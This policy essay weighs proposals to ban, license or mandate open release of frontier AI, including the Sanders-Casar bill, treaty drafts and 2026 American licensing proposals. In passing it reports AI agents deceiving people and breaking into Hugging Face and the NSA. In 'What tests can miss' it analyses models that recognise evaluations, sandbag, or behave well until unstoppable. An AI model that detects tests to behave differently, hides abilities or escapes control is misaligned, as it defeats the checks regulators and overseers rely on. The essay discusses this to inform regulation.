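The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company wanting to build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. It would have to submit a plan before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. After the pause, the bill is mostly a licensing system, with a permanent ban on the most advanced systems. A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what Sanders and Casar call "the corporate death penalty".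 They compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The condition for ending the pause is odd because it doesn't require anyone to show that advanced AI has become safer. A president who disliked the pause could end it by quickly filling the department's posts and publishing permissive rules. If the Senate refused to confirm the department's head, the pause might last for years.

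Critics have focused on the US acting alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into a US pause. The bill would commit the US to seeking international agreements, but the pause would not depend on getting one. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus opposes the bill because its ban is permanent and unilateral. He called for an AI agency at the 2023 Senate hearing and still wants one, and he could accept a temporary pause, perhaps even of several years. A later Congress could repeal the law, which weakens his objection to permanence, but his objection to acting alone is serious if the aim is to stop superintelligence everywhere.

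### Would the bill ban models already in use?

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Whether this is right depends on the version of the definition.

In their summary of 3 September, the sponsors defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. This definition would almost certainly cover today's leading models, because they already write software, translate and solve mathematical problems at least as well as most people, and a "broad range" of tasks doesn't have to be most tasks.

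The text of 23 September is narrower. As Stan describes it, a system has to *beat* human performance in *most* domains or tasks, but this doesn't settle which humans to compare it with. Suppose a regulator tests a model on 100 kinds of intellectual work, and it does better than the average adult on 80 of them but better than the leading specialists on only 30. The model is an illegal superintelligence by the first comparison and an ordinary product by the second. The choice of tasks also matters. A list of exam subjects would favour the model, while one that included running a business for a year might not.

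An alternative test covers AI that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. No current model is known to be able to do this. But the earlier summary counted "undermining the U.S. government" as a form of disempowerment, so a prosecutor could cite the Mythos break-in at the National Security Agency to argue that an existing model meets the test.

The bill's treatment of "superintelligence precursor characteristics" is the hardest part to interpret. These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Roll Call reports that the bill bans systems that display them, but Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign. If these traits are warnings, existing models can stay on the market while officials monitor them. If the traits themselves are illegal, Reason is right,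 because current models can deceive people, as OpenAI's agents did during the Hugging Face incident.

An earlier American bill avoids part of this problem. ETO AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) reproduces a definition under which a system counts as superintelligence only if it has, or could easily gain, *all* the characteristics on a list. This protects ordinary models much better than requiring any one characteristic would, but a dangerous system could fall outside the definition because it lacks just one.

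Tying prison sentences to compute would be fairer, because a developer can calculate a run's FLOP before starting it but often can't know whether the finished model will deceive people. Officials could still use capability tests to order a model off the market, without treating its developers as criminals for a result they didn't foresee.

The British bill has the same basic aim as the American one, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) treats the two as parts of one movement. A British law would affect Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but most frontier developers are American or Chinese. The law's main value would probably be diplomatic, since Britain could press for a global agreement more credibly if it had already passed a ban.

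| Proposal | What it forbids | What it leaves legal |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; further training of existing models above 10²³ | Use of existing models; small models; medium-sized ones with approval; narrow AI and safety evaluations by exception |
| If Anyone Builds It | The same training runs | Much the same, but exceptions need two-thirds of a 15-seat council |
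| Compute cap (2023) | Development above an agreed amount of compute | Everything below the cap |
| MAGIC | Advanced AI development outside one joint laboratory | The laboratory's own work; narrow models |
| Conditional safety treaty | Development that auditors judge too risky | Large models that pass their audits; models below the threshold |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Superintelligence permanently; work on systems at or above 10²⁵ operations during a pause | Systems below 10²⁵ that don't meet the definition; larger ones later, with a charter |

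### When a ban would end

Supporters of a ban usually say that it should last until superintelligence is safe. A treaty needs something more definite. The tens of thousands of people who signed a 2025 statement against superintelligence asked for "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and for strong public support. Scher and colleagues suggest more demanding conditions:

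- Alignment researchers have a record, over several years, of solving the problems they set out to solve.
- Experts agree that the methods would work on a superintelligence.
- Governments can prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
- A globally monitored project exists to do the work cautiously.

World leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. MAGIC would create a joint laboratory at the outset, but here the laboratory is only a possible way out of the ban.

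The record of success would have to come from weaker systems, because the ban forbids the stronger ones. A method that works on every model up to 10²⁴ FLOP may still fail on a much more capable one, particularly if that model can tell when it is being tested. Governments could reduce this problem by raising the limit in steps. The MIRI draft allows the technical body to test new models and propose new limits, so the parties could move from 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁴, study the results for a year or two, and then decide whether to go further. This would give them much better evidence than lifting the ban all at once. However, one of the steps could be too large, and nobody can identify it in advance.

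Consensus is also some way off. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences, cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI better than humans at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Nobody has specified how far that share would have to fall for consensus. A treaty that required unanimity would never end, but if each government could choose its own experts, the treaty might end as soon as one government wanted it to.

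On the earlier assumptions about the deaths that delay would cause, extending the ban by a year is worthwhile if a year of research lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. That threshold is low, which helps to explain why people who think safety research is making progress can support a long ban. But nobody can measure the risk from an unbuilt system to within even ten percentage points, so governments would have to rely on records of success and expert opinion.

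Some researchers hope to shorten the wait by having AI do the alignment research, which Anthropic has made a focus of its work. Scher and colleagues think this might work if developers were much more cautious than they are. But early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem, and more capable ones may not be trustworthy enough to work on it. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they prefer to prepare for decades because governments can end a long ban early and may find it hard to extend a short one.

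Under the MIRI draft, the ban would end only if both the US and China agreed, so either could prolong it for reasons unrelated to safety, such as expecting to lose the race that would follow. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year, the other parties could act to ensure that it did not keep the means to build superintelligence, and the departing country would have to cooperate. A superpower seems unlikely to hand over its chips before leaving. Without such a rule, though, the US or China could use the treaty to slow its rival and then leave when it was ready to race.

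A ban could also end before anyone had met the conditions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may suspect a secret project and have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves. Leaders who were confident that inspectors would find such a project would have less reason to abandon the agreement.

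## The case for licensing

The main attraction of licensing is that the public could get most of the benefits of AI without waiting decades for proof that superintelligence is safe. This depends on whether a regulator can recognise a dangerous model, and people who doubt this usually prefer a ban or much lighter rules.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues, made a fuller argument than Altman's Senate testimony. Several of them worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. They argued that ordinary product rules might fail because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model after deployment, and those abilities spread quickly through theft, copying and open release. They proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report, and some way of enforcing both. The enforcement options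 they considered included licensing and a supervisory authority that could punish violations.

### How a licence would work

Suppose the company from the earlier example, which plans a training run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, works in a country that requires a licence for training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. It can calculate before it starts that it needs a licence. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes separate licences for the data centre, the training run and the deployment. Microsoft, for example, would need approval for its hardware, and OpenAI would need approval to train a model on it and again to sell that model. A simpler law could grant one licence at the outset, which the developer would keep only if it met requirements at each stage.

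The application would describe the planned training run, how the company would protect the model's weights from theft, which tests it would run and which results would make it stop. If the regulator approved, training would begin. Examiners would test partly trained versions at intervals, because a model may acquire a dangerous ability during training, and would test the finished model before release. They would check whether the model can help design a pathogen, break into a computer network or escape its operators' control, and whether its safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them.

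A government agency could do this work or authorise private firms to do it. Private firms could probably hire experts faster, but a developer that chooses its own examiner will be tempted to choose a lenient one. Anthropic's June 2026 framework therefore includes a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that with only about five frontier laboratories, a government service might be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

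As conditions of the licence, Smith suggests limits on who can access the weights, programmes to catch insiders who might steal them, protections in the hardware, and monitoring of users' prompts and the model's responses. The developer would also have to report serious incidents, within 15 days under Anthropic's framework. Examiners would keep testing the model after its release.

If something goes wrong, the regulator can suspend the licence while it investigates, or revoke it. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw it quickly. But by then hospitals, banks and software companies may depend on the model, and the regulator will hesitate to switch it off over a risk that might never materialise. The regulator can refuse a model much more freely before anyone uses it, which is a good reason to do the strictest checks early.

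Smith considers three possible homes for an American regulator: the Commerce Department, which already tests AI and controls chip exports; the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and long experience of keeping nuclear secrets; and a new agency. Smith thinks speed may be the regulator's most important quality, wherever it is housed.

### Licensing a model or a company

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each aircraft design and separately certifies each airline. An AI regulator could similarly license a model, a company or both. A model licence covers a particular set of weights, but developers retrain their models all the time, so someone has to decide when a revised model needs a new licence. A company licence covers the developer's conduct, including its security, its experiments and its use of models that it never sells. It deals better with dangers inside the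 company, but a well-run firm can still release a bad model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also focuses on companies and calls for outsiders to assess their safety and security practices.

Entity-based regulation applies rules to a developer because of the kind of company it is. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for it in 2025, partly because training compute is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do. They suggested annual spending on AI research as a trigger. Anthropic's framework combines compute and company-size thresholds. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

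The financial test spares small firms, but it could also exempt a young company from all the obligations even if it trains a very large model. A training run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 42 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s working at 40% of full speed. At $2 an hour, the company could rent the chips for roughly $83 million. With experiments and salaries, it might spend several times that and still fall below both limits. Anthropic proposes reviewing the criteria at least once a year and eventually replacing compute with measures of capability. That may help, although a developer can't measure a model's capabilities before building it.

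Regulators must also decide whether to license training, release or both. At release, a regulator can examine the finished model, but by then staff may have used it for months and a foreign government may have stolen it. Before training, the regulator has no model to test and can look only at the plan, results from smaller models and the company's record, so a training licence is in practice largely a company licence. An AI regulator could approve training first and release later, much as American nuclear regulators traditionally granted a construction permit and then an operating licence once the plant was ready.

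### Why supporters prefer it to a ban

Amodei is probably the most prominent supporter of something close to licensing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He thinks the size of the risk depends on the choices developers and governments make. If he is right, governments have a strong reason to inspect developers' work and little reason to forbid all of it.

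If licensing works, it would also cause far fewer deaths through delay than a ban. On the earlier, generous assumption that a safe superintelligence would prevent half of all deaths, a 60-day review would result in about 5 million more deaths, equal to 0.06% of the people now alive. The review would be worth it if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points, while a ten-year ban would have to cut it by about four points. But a review that can't detect the danger doesn't reduce the risk, so this comparison favours licensing only if the tests are reasonably good.

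Drug regulation is the most encouraging precedent. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe. The drug went on sale in dozens of other countries and caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, very few of them American. Congress tightened the law in 1962, requiring drug companies to prove that their products work. Supporters of AI licensing hope for examiners who are as willing to refuse approval, and for rules that get stricter as evidence accumulates.

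Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws, because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take and early rules might have created paperwork while missing the worst of them. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough to justify compulsory testing and a government power to block or reverse a release. He adds that the strongest systems may soon resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, and might then need stricter rules. Supporters of a ban would object to waiting for evidence that stricter rules are needed, because that evidence might be a disaster.

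Licensing can also become almost a ban. US regulators approved no new nuclear reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012, although high costs and weak demand were a large part of the reason. Amodei himself complains that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, which is somewhat at odds with citing drugs as a model for regulating AI. If an AI regulator took even one year, the models it approved would already be out of date.

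### Licensing across borders

In a 2025 paper on four institutions for governing frontier AI, Haydn Belfield proposes extending licensing across borders by controlling access to chips. Each country would run its own system of risk assessments, approvals before training and checks before release. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would certify these national systems, and countries without certification could not import advanced chips.

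This would require much less of governments than the MIRI treaty. They would keep their own regulators, their companies could keep building frontier models, and they would have a commercial reason to join. But the agency would have little leverage over a country that makes its own advanced chips. It would also have to refuse certification to powerful members whose regulators were too lenient, which international agencies usually find difficult.

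### The American proposals of 2026

Under a licensing law, a developer must wait for approval. Most American proposals in 2026 lack this requirement, although news reports often describe them in similar terms.

Companies can refuse the testing that President Trump's June order asks for. By late July the White House was reportedly close to finalizing the review process. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, notes that it was still unclear what counted as a frontier model and whether the scheme was truly voluntary. The doubt was reasonable, because a company that remembers the export controls on Anthropic's models would hardly feel free to refuse.

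Altman asked for licences in 2023, but in June 2026 he urged Congress to reject compulsory approval before release. He wanted more money and scientists for testing at the Commerce Department instead, according to *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026). A blueprint that OpenAI published the same week would make evaluation before release mandatory and have the department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), carry it out. Khan reviewed each provision of the blueprint and found that CAISI could not block a model, and that the developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed its deadline.

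The deadline matters a lot if CAISI is short of staff. Suppose five companies each submit six models a year, and a team needs eight weeks to test each model. One team can test about six models a year, so CAISI would need five teams. With three, it would finish 18 of the 30. Companies could release the other 12 without a completed evaluation under OpenAI's blueprint, but they would have to wait under a licensing law, and the queue would grow by 12 models a year.

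In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI supports federal testing to prevent harm, rather than relying mainly on accountability afterward. Testing alone seems unlikely to prevent harm, because under OpenAI's own blueprint a company could release a model that had failed the tests and face the consequences later.

OpenAI moved somewhat further in September. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called on the company's behalf for mandatory national rules based on capability, with independent assessment, incident reports and required monitoring of models for misaligned behaviour. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists compulsory evaluation gates before deployment among the requests. But Lehane does not ask Congress to require such gates, and describes one only as OpenAI's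 own practice for its Astra model before wider use inside the company. Less than a week later, OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require independent audits of the largest developers. This was its first support for a federal mandate of that kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Such audits can expose bad practice, but they do not themselves require developers to hold a licence.

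Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a stronger bill. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and let the government block certain unsafe models, though a company could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that, as of mid-September, there was no public text and the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. As described, the bill would give the government a veto, and a company could go ahead unless the government objected. A veto can be nearly as strict as a licence, but only if officials examine every model in time to object.

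Amodei's essay of 30 November goes further than any of these. The government, or testers it licenses, would examine every frontier model, and the government could block training and internal use as well as commercial release (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei also wants a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, such as a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build its successors. If companies had to wait for the government's decision, such a law would in effect be a licensing system.

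Anthropic already observes a 14-day waiting period and has put off training its next model from November to January. The delay presumably disadvantages the company, but two weeks is not long to find a hidden fault, and a company can drop a voluntary rule at any time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with several of Amodei's proposals but considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate". Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

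| Proposal | Check on the developer | Can the government refuse? | Is it licensing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's June order | Voluntary testing before full release | Not under the order itself | No, though officials have used export controls to similar effect |
| OpenAI's June blueprint | Mandatory evaluation before release | No | No |
| Senate draft | Testing, with the details undecided | Yes, for certain unsafe models | A veto over release |
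| Anthropic's June framework | Mandatory outside testing | Yes, and it can reverse a release | Close to a release licence |
| Amodei's November principles | Risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators | Yes, including training and internal use | Close to a licence for both training and release |

The charter in the Sanders-Casar bill is more plainly a licence than anything in the table.

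A federal law could also leave developers with fewer obligations than they have now. OpenAI's blueprint and the Senate draft would both override state AI laws. California's SB 53 is already in force, but CAISI has no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. Khan warns that if Congress overrides state laws before the federal system works, the resulting gap could last for years. Amodei, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, wants states to remain free to go further in most areas. He also thinks companies should stay liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they followed every rule, so that official approval doesn't become a legal defense.

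Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and say AI will be a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton the Trump administration would veto anything they passed.

### China's filing system

China already has something close to licensing for chatbots. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China if its service could influence public opinion. Although the law calls this a filing, the company can't properly launch the service until officials accept it. The agency had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

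A Chinese technical standard from 2024 illustrates the tests. Assessors ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones. Many of the questions are about politics, and few concern loss of control.

China has shown that a large country can put hundreds of AI services through an official check without stopping its industry. This is weak evidence that examiners could recognise a dangerous frontier model, because China's examiners don't look for one. The rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they do little to restrict training.

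### What tests can miss

Examiners can show that a model can do something dangerous much more easily than they can show that it can't. Getting it to plan a workable attack on a power grid proves that it has the ability, but if they fail, a cleverer user may still succeed after release. Smith observed in 2024 that even leading developers were discovering new abilities and safety problems in models they had already deployed.

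Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. If a model fails with probability p on each test, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n clean tests, examiners can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that it is below one in a million, they would need about 3 million clean tests. Even at one failure per million conversations, a popular model that might handle 100 million conversations daily would fail about 100 times a day.

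A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model may have behaved as it would have anyway, but good behaviour in a test is less informative when the model has considered that it might be in one.

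Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would behave dangerously when nobody is watching, and that a safe model passes the tests 95% of the time. If a dangerous model can't recognise the tests and passes only 20% of the time, then a pass reduces the chance of danger to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%.

If dangerous models can detect the tests and pass them 90% of the time, a pass only lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 9.5%, so the regulator learns almost nothing from it.

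Supporters of licensing can reasonably reply that a model's ability to recognise a test matters less when examiners want to know what it can do than when they want to know how it will choose to behave, although a model could hide its abilities by answering badly on purpose. Examiners also don't have to rely on the model's answers. Amodei's embedded evaluators could study a company's safety practices and risk controls. A regulator could first grant a limited licence for a few closely monitored customers and extend it later.

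These measures would probably catch many faults in models like today's, but they are much less reassuring about a system that could behave well until nobody was able to stop it.

### Falling costs and small competitors

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, object that malicious developers would ignore the law. Governments could watch data centres to catch them, but as training became cheaper they would have to watch smaller and smaller ones. Their example is Falcon, then one of the best open models, which was trained on 384 Nvidia A100 chips for 60 days. At the rental prices Kapoor and Narayanan quote, that would cost $0.8 million to $2.3 million, and they estimate that Falcon's developers could have paid less than $1 million.

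Falcon is a slightly unfair example, because training it took only about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, far below a licensing threshold of 10²⁵. But the trend supports them. They cite a 44-fold fall in the cost of training an image classifier between 2012 and 2019, or a halving about every 15 months. At that rate, an $83 million training run would cost $1 million after about eight years. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language model performance was halving roughly every eight months, which would shorten this to a little over four years even if chips got no cheaper.

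Kapoor and Narayanan are probably right that licensing can delay the spread of any particular level of capability by only a few years. The delay is still useful if people use it to prepare defences. New dangers are likely to appear first in the most capable models, which come from a handful of companies that a regulator can easily find. While only those companies have such a model, software developers can fix the weaknesses it exploits and gene-synthesis firms can start screening their orders. Anthropic's framework encourages both. For a danger with no good defence, the delay would only postpone the harm.

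Kapoor and Narayanan also expect licences to favour the few companies that can get them. If thousands of apps then relied on the same model, a single security flaw could affect them all, and a job applicant rejected by one hiring tool might be rejected everywhere. Lehane responds that the rules should cover only a handful of well-funded laboratories and leave startups alone. But Khan compares OpenAI's proposed audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier. If approval cost $10 million, that would be 1% of an established company's $1 billion research budget, but 12% of the cost of a newcomer's $83 million training run. A government could remove most of this cost by doing the testing at public expense, but the delay would remain.

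Kapoor and Narayanan also saw the 2023 lobbying for licences as regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. That view looks less convincing now that Altman has lobbied against compulsory approval, since a company hoping to shut out its rivals would presumably welcome it. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote two of the main proposals for regulating themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather have a varied group of academics, companies and non-profits build and evaluate the most advanced models, because they think more people working openly would find more of the risks.

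## The case for requiring open release

Most defenders of open models want governments to leave open release alone. Hardly anyone asks for a law requiring companies to publish their models, and Kapoor and Narayanan, who favour openness, do not ask for one. This difference is easy to miss because people use "supporting open source" for four quite different policies.

### Four policies on openness

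- A government can allow open release. This is the live dispute in Washington. According to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI*, the White House and Congress have been considering proposals to ban or severely limit open-weight models since the Chinese company Moonshot AI released one called Kimi K3.
- It can exempt open models from rules that apply to closed ones, as the European Union does with some of its paperwork.
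- It can fund them, for example by paying for computing power or university laboratories.
- It can require developers to publish their models.

The best-known advocates of open release defend the freedom to publish but don't ask for a requirement. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter dated 24 July, warns against "premature restrictions". Its more than 200 signatories, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic, ask for more computing power for startups and researchers, shared datasets and tools, and the freedom to publish. OpenAI and Google would presumably not have signed a request for a duty to publish. James Landay of Stanford HAI wants much fuller openness than the signatories do, but looks to universities to provide it. Reason reports that a US Commerce Department agency also defended permission in 2024, when it advised the government to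 "refrain from immediately restricting" open weights.

The clearest proposal for mandatory release is modest. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi et al., 2025) would make developers publish a small model related to each frontier model but let them keep the frontier model itself private. Nobody has made a comparably detailed case for forcing companies to publish their best models, so that case has to be assembled from arguments that people usually make for allowing open release.

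### What openness is supposed to achieve

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made an early version of the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper from the same year that proposed standards and possibly licences. He argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never be used for harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. The only way to stop the public from misusing a model is to withhold it and offer a restricted service instead, such as a chatbot. But the developer's staff would still have full access to the model, as would anyone who stole it, and others could train their own if they could afford to. These groups could retrain their models, study the internals and use them to build better ones, which would increase their lead over the public. If AI becomes as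 powerful as its developers expect, Howard thinks these groups could become more powerful than any state.

The argument about power gets stronger as AI improves. Howard's reassurance about safety is less convincing. He expects the many people with good intentions to protect society from the few with bad ones, as they do in computer security. This could work for dangers that defenders can fix quickly, but it offers little protection from a system that nobody controls. He also claims that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which rules on public applications would probably not have covered.

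Supporters now make four main arguments, and all of them have limits.

Open release can let outsiders find faults that a company missed or hid. Microsoft and the other signatories point out that closed models can fail in ways that nobody outside can detect. Access to the training data matters as much as access to the weights. Nobel and colleagues describe an investigation that found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used open training dataset. Outsiders could not have searched the dataset if it had been secret, but developers had already trained popular image generators on it before the images were found. Outside scrutiny is also harder for AI than for ordinary software, because nobody can read a file of weights line by line as a programmer reads source code.

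Competition should bring prices down, since any firm can host or adapt an open model. Many of the letter's signatories sell chips, cloud services or applications, and cheap models increase demand for all three, though this financial interest doesn't make them wrong. Still, Nobel and colleagues think opening the weights achieves little while a handful of firms control the computing power.

Local control means a hospital can run a model on its own machines, keep its patients' data there and avoid depending on one supplier. Stanford HAI's Landay cites the Commerce Department order that took two of Anthropic's models offline. Customers who had downloaded an open model could have kept using it. But the hardware for a large model is expensive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and even at half a byte each, its weights would fill the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost more than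 $500,000 at 2025 prices.

Finally, open release stops a few companies from deciding who may use the most powerful systems, at what price and with whose values built in. This is Howard's argument again, and it best supports a legal duty to release models openly.

### Why permission might not be enough

Companies are most likely to stop publishing once their models become valuable. OpenAI released the code and weights of GPT-1, its first language model. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), some observers noticed that the industry turned to secrecy at about the time models became economically useful. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg championed open models in 2024, but a year later he wrote that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". If Howard is right about power, the public most needs access to the models that companies have the strongest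 reason to withhold.

A good reply is that the market has kept producing open models without a mandate. The number of open-weight models has grown faster than the number of closed ones since 2023, and Nobel and colleagues cite an estimate that open models often trail closed ones by only about three months. While that continues, a duty to publish would give the public only slightly better models than it would otherwise have. But this reply depends on companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba continuing to give away very expensive work, which they could stop doing at any time.

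An open-release mandate could also make development more reckless. *Unbundling AI Openness*, an earlier draft of the article by Nobel and colleagues, cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2017 argument that openness may leave the winner of an AI race no time for safety methods that cause delay. A company with a six-month lead can spend three months on extra tests and still be first. If it has to publish each model when it finishes training, its rivals catch up almost at once. This is a serious objection to a mandate without a ban, but a much weaker one if a ban has already stopped the race at the frontier.

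### A duty inside a ban

A ban can create a monopoly that its supporters don't want. Under the MIRI draft, the company with the best closed model on the day of signing could keep selling that model for decades, and the law would protect the company from new competitors. This is close to what Howard feared.

Companies would compete to get the most from training runs below the legal limit. A laboratory that found a more efficient method would have an exclusive product, and perhaps the best new model anyone could legally train. The ban would therefore reward research into algorithmic efficiency, which weakens the ban.

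If the law required developers to publish every permitted model, nobody would gain an exclusive product from permitted work. If a company spent heavily to reach the limit, its rivals would offer the same model within days. It would therefore have less reason to push against the limit or lobby for exceptions, though it would also have less reason to invest in useful models. Publication might also help inspectors, because anyone could test a published model. If it was far more capable than its declared training compute would normally allow, inspectors would have good reason to visit the developer.

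This answer is incomplete. Publishing the training code would give an efficient new method to everyone, including people planning to cheat, so the treaty might have to keep some code secret. A duty covering only new models would leave the old monopoly in place, but the old models are the most capable and therefore the riskiest to release. None of the treaty drafts described earlier includes such a duty.

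### Which models, and what to publish

Lawmakers would have to stop companies from avoiding a duty to release models openly by keeping them in-house. EU law offers a partial solution. In guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) treats a model as being on the market if a company uses it internally for something essential to a product or service, or in a way that affects people's rights. Under that definition, a bank that used its own unreleased model to assess loans would have to release it. A model used only to do AI research might still be exempt. Requiring publication after any training run above a set compute threshold would cover both cases.

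Lawmakers would also have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. The Commission treats it as new if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, that is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A hospital that adapts the model to its own records would use a tiny fraction of this, and it should not publish the result. But a company could use a quarter of the original compute to teach the same open model to write software, and keep the improved model closed. A mandate would probably need a threshold lower than a third and an exception for models trained on confidential records.

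Ball's draft statute has ready-made definitions of open-weights and open-source release. For an open-source release, the developer has to publish the training data itself, under a recognised open-source licence. There are several positions between that and publishing only the weights:

- The Open Source Initiative's definition requires weights and code, but accepts that developers can't always release data, for example when it contains personal information. Very few models meet even this definition, according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025).
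- Singapore's framework expects open-source models to come with everything needed to retrain them from scratch, as *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) notes. This describes what an open-source model should provide, which is different from requiring every developer to make one.
- The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework sorts releases into classes. DeepSeek R1, which came with weights and training methods but no data, was in Class III, according to *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026).

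The non-profit Allen Institute for AI has shown that full openness is possible by releasing powerful models with their training data, weights and code. But requiring all developers to publish their training data would force them either to distribute other people's books and private details or to train on much less. A more practical mandate would require them to release weights and code, along with a detailed description of the training data that independent auditors could check against the data itself.

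The law would also have to specify the licence. Leading developers tend to write their own, and *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) finds no settled consensus on how open-source principles apply to weights. Meta's licence for Llama 2, for instance, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission to use the model. If developers could choose their own terms, some would publish models that their competitors could download but would not be allowed to use.

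### Delay and the security exception

Delaying release lets the developer earn money from the model first and gives it time to find dangerous faults. But if open models trail closed ones by three months, open rivals would probably have overtaken a model released after a year. Researchers could still learn from it, but it would do little for competition. Under a ban on frontier research, models would improve more slowly, so the developer would have a valuable exclusive product for the year and the model would still be useful to the public when released.

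Almost any mandate would need an exception for models that are too dangerous to publish, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no commonly adopted standard for when an advanced model should be open-weight. Companies would have a reason to exaggerate the danger, so a regulator should decide which models qualify, and the developer should have to show why its model must stay closed.

Exempting dangerous models from mandatory release also creates a perverse incentive. Suppose two companies train models of the same size. The first company's model is harmless, so the company has to give it away. The second company's model can help plan a cyberattack, so the company gets an exemption and sells access without competition. The law has rewarded the second company for building the more dangerous model. To avoid this, a mandate could either bar the company from using or selling an exempted model or transfer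 control of the model to a public laboratory. A regulator could also require the company to share the model with a few approved organisations, although each extra copy would make theft easier.

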